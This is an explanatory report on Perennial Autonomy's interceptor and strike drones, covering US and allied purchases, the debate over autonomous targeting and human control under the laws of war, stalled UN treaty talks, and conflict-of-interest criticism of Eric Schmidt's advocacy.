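The Merops interceptor's past results may also be a poor guide to how it will perform in future. Russia now flies jet-powered Shaheds at up to 400 km/h, according to To Vima, while Merops reaches about 280 km/h. The interceptor could still meet a faster drone head-on, but it could not catch one from behind.

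### From combat record to orders

Allied armies may have seen better data in private, but in public they justified their purchases mainly by the drones' use in Ukraine. At least 20 drones crossed into Polish airspace in September 2025, and another incursion into Romania followed within days. A US Army team then watched Merops in live demonstrations and immediately bought 50 systems for trials and operational use, according to Hepburn. Within 48 hours of the demonstration, the Army had also arranged to borrow about $6 million worth of Merops, Hornet and Bumblebee equipment. In the article, which the Army published, Hepburn presents the speed of the deal as an achievement and attributes it to the system's effectiveness in Ukraine.

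A much larger order followed when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days, at about $15,000 each, according to TWZ's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*. That comes to about $195 million. In March, Hepburn was already describing the interceptors as defending US forces. However, American troops did not make their first combat interception with Merops until July, in Kuwait, according to a Business Insider report cited in InternetUA's *США збили "Шахед" дроном-перехоплювачем, який протестували в Україні* (2026). If that is correct, the Army made its largest known purchase from the company months before American troops first used Merops to shoot down a target in combat.

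The Ukrainian P1-Sun interceptor costs about $3,000, a fifth of the price of Merops, but TWZ had reported that Ukrainian companies could not export their interceptors. This gave an American company with a combat record in Ukraine an advantage in selling to the Army. Some of Ekonomichna Pravda's sources resented this and argued that Schmidt was using the country as a testing ground for technology that he could later sell elsewhere at a higher price, Scroll.media reported. The cost price that Ukraine pays is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the difference.

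The Pentagon has been more cautious with the Bumblebee. On 30 January 2026 its counter-drone task force awarded a $5.2 million agreement for the V2 model (Scher, 2026, *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*). A spokesperson withheld the number of drones for security reasons, according to Defense Daily's *JIATF-401 Acquiring Bumblebee Counter-UAS Drones For Operational Assessment*. By July the task force had evaluated the drone for nine weeks but had not decided whether to move it to the next stage of testing.

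In May the same task force awarded the company a three-year contract covering Merops, Bumblebee and Hornet. *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026) reports a "$500 million ceiling" on the contract. The Pentagon may order up to that amount but is not committed to spending it. As of 8 July it had ordered nothing under the contract, according to *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026). Headlines about a $500 million deal therefore overstated the company's sales.

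The Marine Corps was at an earlier stage. Singsit (2026) reported in *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack* that the 2nd Marine Division had finished several days of training and demonstrations with the company by early August.

Drone Dominance, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy cheap drones through a series of contests, provides the strongest public comparison between Perennial Autonomy and other manufacturers. Perennial Autonomy came first in the "deep-strike" category, in which operators attacked from beyond the range of enemy defences. The Pentagon ordered 8,000 of its drones, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). Neros, another Californian company, won the confined-environment category, came third in deep strike and received an order for 14,000.

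Unlike the Ukrainian figures, these rankings come from a customer that tested drones against one another. But the field was weak in one respect, because most of the competing start-ups had failed to build a drone without Chinese parts, according to The Information.

| Date | Buyer | Purchase | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | US Army, for NATO's eastern flank | 50 Merops systems | Not given; a further $6 million of equipment on loan |
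| January 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | Bumblebee V2, number withheld | $5.2 million |
| Early 2026 | US Army, for the Middle East | 13,000 Merops interceptors | About $195 million, at Driscoll's price |
| May 2026 | Lithuania | 48 Merops interceptors (Magill) | Not given |
| May 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | Right to order all three products | Up to $500 million; no orders by 8 July |
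| By October 2026 | Pentagon, through Drone Dominance | 8,000 drones | Not given |

European demand has led the company to plan production near Munich with the German manufacturer Twentyfour Industries, Militarnyi reported. In the United States, Merops took 142 days to become a "program of record", an established Army programme rather than an emergency purchase, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026). That status makes further orders more likely, but they may not all go to Perennial Autonomy. On 23 June the Army opened a Low-Cost Interceptor programme to develop a version of the drone that the Army would own, C4ISRNet reported. If the programme succeeds, the Army could ask other manufacturers to build that version.

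## The dispute over autonomous weapons and Schmidt's roles

Schmidt's company has drawn him into two disputes. One is about how far armies should let software make the decision to kill. The other is about his arguing for AI-guided drones in leading newspapers and magazines while owning a company that makes them.

### Schmidt's case for AI-guided drones

Schmidt's argument starts from Ukraine's shortage of people and weapons. In *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2024, he argued that Russia had a larger population and could make or buy about 100,000 drones a month, twice as many as Ukraine. In September 2026, after a summer trip to the front, he wrote in the Washington Post that one commander had told him his unit no longer looked for new targets because it lacked the drones to hit those it had already found. According to InoSMI's Russian translation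 of the article, Schmidt urged the West to send interceptors, munitions and long-range weapons, and to treat Ukraine's arms industry as its own.

This is an argument for more drones, and most drones still have pilots. It supports autonomy only if pilots are scarce or in danger, and Schmidt thinks they are both. He told Gardels in *AI & Drones*, an interview for the magazine Noema, that the drone operator is now the most valuable target on the battlefield. But in the 2024 article he wrote that remote operation "will not necessarily lower the human cost", and cited estimates of 100 to 200 deaths a day on each side in the fighting he had heard about near Avdiivka.

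He also makes a more direct argument for autonomy, based on jamming. He told Gardels that a drone that loses its operator "either becomes useless or finishes the engagement on its own", and that every serious army will choose the second. However, his own experience shows that armies have reasons to keep the operator connected. He told the Milken Institute audience in 2025 that he had once expected drones that could find and hit a target using AI to be good enough. They weren't, because targets move, people want to see what they are attacking, and Ukraine's reward system requires proof of a kill. Better software could weaken all of these practical reasons for human control except the wish to see the target.

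Schmidt also hopes that drones will prevent wars. He said at the Milken Institute that if two opponents each had a million drones, neither could predict the outcome and both would be too frightened to fight. He added that this view "may be naive". He proposed defending Taiwan with unmanned boats that could sink a Chinese landing force crossing the strait. This case for deterrence is more convincing because it depends on stopping one particular operation rather than on general fear.

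Other writers expect the opposite effect. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, warns that unmanned warfare might put civilians at greater risk and make wars harder to stop. Gardels, in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, worries that fast-changing weapons will make even well-armed states insecure enough to start a war before a rival pulls ahead. Schmidt himself made part of the case against deterrence when he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that cheap drones make attacking much easier (Milley and Schmidt, 2024, *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*).

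### How much human control he promises

Schmidt has acknowledged that the technology is troubling. "There's an awful lot of moral issues here," he said in an extract from the book *New Cold Wars*, which the Australian Financial Review published as *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine*. The extract says that after autumn 2023 he had begun to fund cheap autonomous drones that would fly in swarms and keep communicating with one another after losing contact with their operators.

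In December 2024, Schmidt told the American broadcaster PBS that AI should control networks of armed drones while people stayed well behind them and kept "meaningful" control, according to Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful*. In 2026 he told Gardels more specifically that people would supervise the system and step in when something looked wrong, while "not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". He compared this to a commander delegating decisions to subordinates.

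That is a weaker commitment than the one from the unnamed source close to his company, who said that a person must designate each Bumblebee's target. The two statements are consistent if the source was describing today's product and Schmidt was predicting future wars. But Schmidt doesn't promise in his interviews that the company will always require a person to choose the target.

He attributes the change to what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". An army that needs a person's approval for every shot may lose to an enemy that doesn't, and he doubts that democracies could accept this for long. He presents it as a warning and compares it to poison gas in the First World War, which both sides came to use despite earlier promises not to.

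His opponents can also use the comparison. After the First World War, states banned the use of gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and the main armies in Europe largely kept it off the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation. It is less clear whether such restraint could work for autonomous drones, because gas was easy to recognise, whereas a drone that chose its own target looks just like one whose pilot chose it. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the software or the records of the attack.

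### The objections: responsibility, law and spread

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, called on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Schmidt used almost the same phrase on PBS, but the ICRC wants binding limits on what a weapon may do, while Schmidt leaves the army to decide how much control is meaningful.

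Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, have long argued that autonomous weapons would leave no one clearly responsible for unlawful deaths. For example, if an operator approves an attack on a military truck and the software hits a bus instead, the operator did not intend it, the commander may have had no reason to expect it, and a programmer thousands of kilometres away is hard to prosecute. Supporters of these weapons reply that whoever launches one remains responsible for using it lawfully. This answer works when the operator ignored a known fault, but less well when the fault was unknown, since war-crimes law generally punishes intent or recklessness, not honest mistakes.

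Video could help settle such cases, and the proof-of-kill rule gives Ukrainian crews a reason to record their strikes. But a drone that has lost its link can't send back video of its last seconds, so the attacks that rely most on the software will be the hardest to investigate unless a second drone films them.

The campaigners' other main legal objection concerns the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Image recognition can help with part of the first task, such as identifying a tank, but it is much less suited to judging whether a soldier is surrendering or whether destroying a truck justifies the danger to people beside it.

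Schmidt replies that precision reduces harm. He told Gardels that FPV drones flown by trained operators had caused "minimal collateral damage" in the engagements he had seen, and that a drone through one window is far better than artillery flattening a city block. The comparison with artillery is fair, but his evidence comes from drones with skilled pilots, so it is of little use for judging drones that choose their own targets. Milley and Schmidt were more cautious in 2024, when they wrote that civilian casualty rates in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that wars were becoming less deadly.

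Their article also shows that a person can formally approve an attack but have almost no time to question it. They cite a report in +972 Magazine that people spent only 20 seconds authorising each attack proposed by Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies suspected militants.

Cheap autonomous weapons may also spread to armed groups. Milley and Schmidt note that Islamic State was already dropping small munitions from drones in 2016, and that the Houthis in Yemen have used drones against ships in the Red Sea. They argue that the United States should lead in the technology and make sure that armies use it ethically. But at the Milken Institute, Schmidt said that Russia generally adopts a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks. If that is right, a technical lead offers little control over who uses the technology next. A treaty wouldn't bind armed groups either, though it could restrict the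 companies and states that supply them.

### When the link fails and the scene changes

The company answers these objections mainly by saying that a person selects the target. That answer is hardest to defend if the drone loses its link after the selection and a civilian car then pulls up beside the truck that the pilot chose.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who has lost the link to a drone can't do either, even if the scene has changed since the pilot chose to attack.

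Armies have long accepted a similar risk with artillery, since a shell can be in the air for more than half a minute and no one can recall it. By that standard, the Hornet's dive of roughly five to nine seconds looks acceptable, and its warhead is smaller than a typical artillery shell. But because a guided drone follows the vehicle, it may explode somewhere the pilot never looked at, whereas a gunner can check the area around the place they choose to hit.

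The length of the unsupervised flight therefore matters, and jamming gives engineers a reason to increase it. In nine seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 125 metres. If a drone flying at the Hornet's diving speed of 200 km/h locked on from 2,000 metres, the distance reported for the Underdog guidance module, it would need 36 seconds to arrive, and the car could cover 500 metres. A person would have chosen the target in both cases, but the pilot would know far less about where the second attack would end.

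The claim fails completely if the software switches to another target. If that is how some Hornets came to attack infantry, no person selected those soldiers, even though a person had approved the attack.

A manufacturer could reduce these risks by limiting how long a drone may fly without contact, or by making it abandon the attack when another vehicle or a person enters the blast area. Either safeguard would prevent some strikes that would otherwise succeed. Perennial Autonomy has not said publicly whether its drones have them.

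### What US rules require, and the UN talks

US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It also requires realistic testing, and senior Pentagon officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

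The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review only if they have no mode designed for autonomous attack. The Azov officer's remark about the Hornet therefore matters to American buyers, because if the standard model can select targets by itself, a policy of never using that function would not be enough to avoid the review. Merops could avoid it more easily, because the directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases against incoming drones and missiles.

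No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Government experts have discussed them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, about half the UN's membership, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

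The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 20 November the conference extended the experts' work on a draft text until 2028 but did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Ukraine and its suppliers will therefore work without a specific treaty for at least two more years, while both armies improve their software within weeks.

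### Russia's accusation about the Hornet

In June 2026 Russia accused Ukraine of hitting civilian objects with Hornets. Russian state media carried the claim, and no independent investigation appears to have confirmed it.

The accusation could be true, since a truck carrying food to a town can look much like one carrying food to soldiers. But Russia has an interest in discrediting a weapon that is hurting its logistics, and the strikes happen behind its lines, where outside investigators can rarely work. Wreckage could prove that a Hornet hit a particular vehicle. To show that the attack was unlawful, or that the software was at fault, an investigator would also need to know what the vehicle was doing, what the operator saw and whether the drone changed target.

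### The conflict-of-interest charge

Complaints about Schmidt's overlapping roles are older than White Stork. In December 2022 he and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, published an essay in The Atlantic that urged the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) objected that the essay did not disclose the two men's financial interests. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in military AI, and Work chaired a company that sold AI for national security.

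The same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary to investigate possible conflicts between Schmidt's investments and his government advisory work, according to Transcend's *AI Warlords and the Military-Industrial Complex* (2025). The article, which is strongly hostile, reports finding no record of a reply. The drone company did not yet exist, so these complaints can't have been about it.

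Schmidt remained influential in Washington after leaving his government posts. He chairs and funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the AI commission he had led. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes the think tank's annual exhibition, where technology executives mixed with uniformed officers while drones flew overhead. At the Milken Institute a month before the exhibition, the host told the audience that Schmidt "advises the Pentagon", but did not mention that he owned a drone company.

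The opinion articles are the clearest evidence for the charge. In July 2023 Schmidt wrote in the Wall Street Journal about the importance of kamikaze drones, and his think tank published a longer version, *The Future of War Seen on the Battlefields of Ukraine*. His representatives filed the first known company papers the following month. On 22 January 2024, Foreign Affairs published his call for allies to fund Ukraine's drone effort. Forbes revealed White Stork's name the next day.

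The second article is the most damaging. It described the need for drones that could resist jamming, which White Stork was building. Schmidt wrote that he had devoted time and money to Ukraine, "supporting both humanitarian causes and Ukraine's tech ecosystem", which sounds like charity. His author note listed his think tank, his years at Google and a book, but did not mention a drone company.

Schmidt's later disclosures were better, though inconsistent. In August 2025, *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* disclosed that he was "currently an investor in companies supplying drones to Ukraine". Transcend still called the essay an advertorial and did not mention the disclosure.

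| Date | Publication | What he urged | Interest stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Atlantic | Faster military use of AI | None, according to Responsible Statecraft |
| January 2024 | Foreign Affairs | Allied support for Ukrainian drones and defences | General support for Ukraine's technology sector |
| September 2024 | Foreign Affairs, with Milley | Buying drones from start-ups | "Longtime investor in defense technology companies" |
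| August 2025 | Foreign Affairs | Learning from Ukraine's drone war | Investor in companies supplying drones to Ukraine |
| September 2026 | Washington Post | Interceptors and other weapons for Ukraine | In the translated text, that he helps Ukraine's military develop technology |

The Washington Post article is a partial return to the earlier practice. Schmidt asked the West to supply interceptors, which his company makes, but the translated text doesn't name any of his companies. The Moscow Times' *«Предстоящая зима будет решающей». Экс-гендиректор Google призвал Запад вкладываться в оборону Украины* (2026) told its readers that he had founded a company that makes one of Ukraine's most effective drones. The connection was public knowledge by then, so the omission hid much less than it would have in January 2024.

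### The replies on Schmidt's behalf

Gizmodo concluded in 2024 that Schmidt had been "just talking up White Stork" in his writing about drones. That goes too far, because he had been predicting that AI would transform war since at least 2021, two years before he founded the company. He probably invested because of his beliefs rather than the other way round. Readers still needed to know about the investment, since an owner can sincerely believe in a product and overestimate it.

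The company's need for secrecy does not excuse the omission. In 2025, Schmidt used a single sentence to disclose his interest without naming a company, a drone or a factory, and he could have included a similar one in January 2024.

Another defence is that Ukraine buys the drones at cost, so Schmidt makes no profit from the country he is helping. This applies only to Ukraine, and selling at cost there can be generous while still benefiting the company, which gains test results and a combat record. In The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here*, Ian Laffey, the founder of another American drone start-up, called the data from the war "very valuable" and explained that developers need thousands of hours of flights to train their software.

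The 2025 memorandum shows that Ukraine's leaders also wanted Schmidt's help, which is a good answer to the charge that he imposed an experiment on the country. It does not address the complaint about disclosure, which concerns the Western readers and taxpayers he was asking to pay for more weapons.

Schmidt's expertise has had public value. In January 2024 he warned that jamming was defeating American weapons and predicted that both armies would concentrate on destroying each other's drones, as they have since done. Few other commentators had his access to commanders or had tried to build the weapons themselves, so the business made his advice better informed. He was unusually frank when he told Stanford students that he was now a "licensed arms dealer", but he had been less frank with the readers of Foreign Affairs three months earlier.

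### Google, Anthropic and the limits that companies set

In 2018, Schmidt's former company, Google, had a $14 million contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find possible targets in drone footage. Employees revolted and Google withdrew, the Australian Financial Review recounts, but other contractors took over and the US military later used a descendant of the system to support Ukraine. Schmidt, who then chaired the Defense Innovation Board, disagreed with the protesters and urged the Pentagon to "continue down the pathway that Project Maven paved", according to testimony quoted by The Verge Today.

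After the revolt, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025 and adopted reasoning close to Schmidt's, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

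Unlike the other two companies, Perennial Autonomy works only on weapons, so people who object to them are unlikely to work there. An unnamed source said the company opposes fully autonomous targeting, but no published contract term requires customers to respect that position. If the drone's software allows it, another Ukrainian unit or a later customer could drop the Azov unit's rule that a person must decide.
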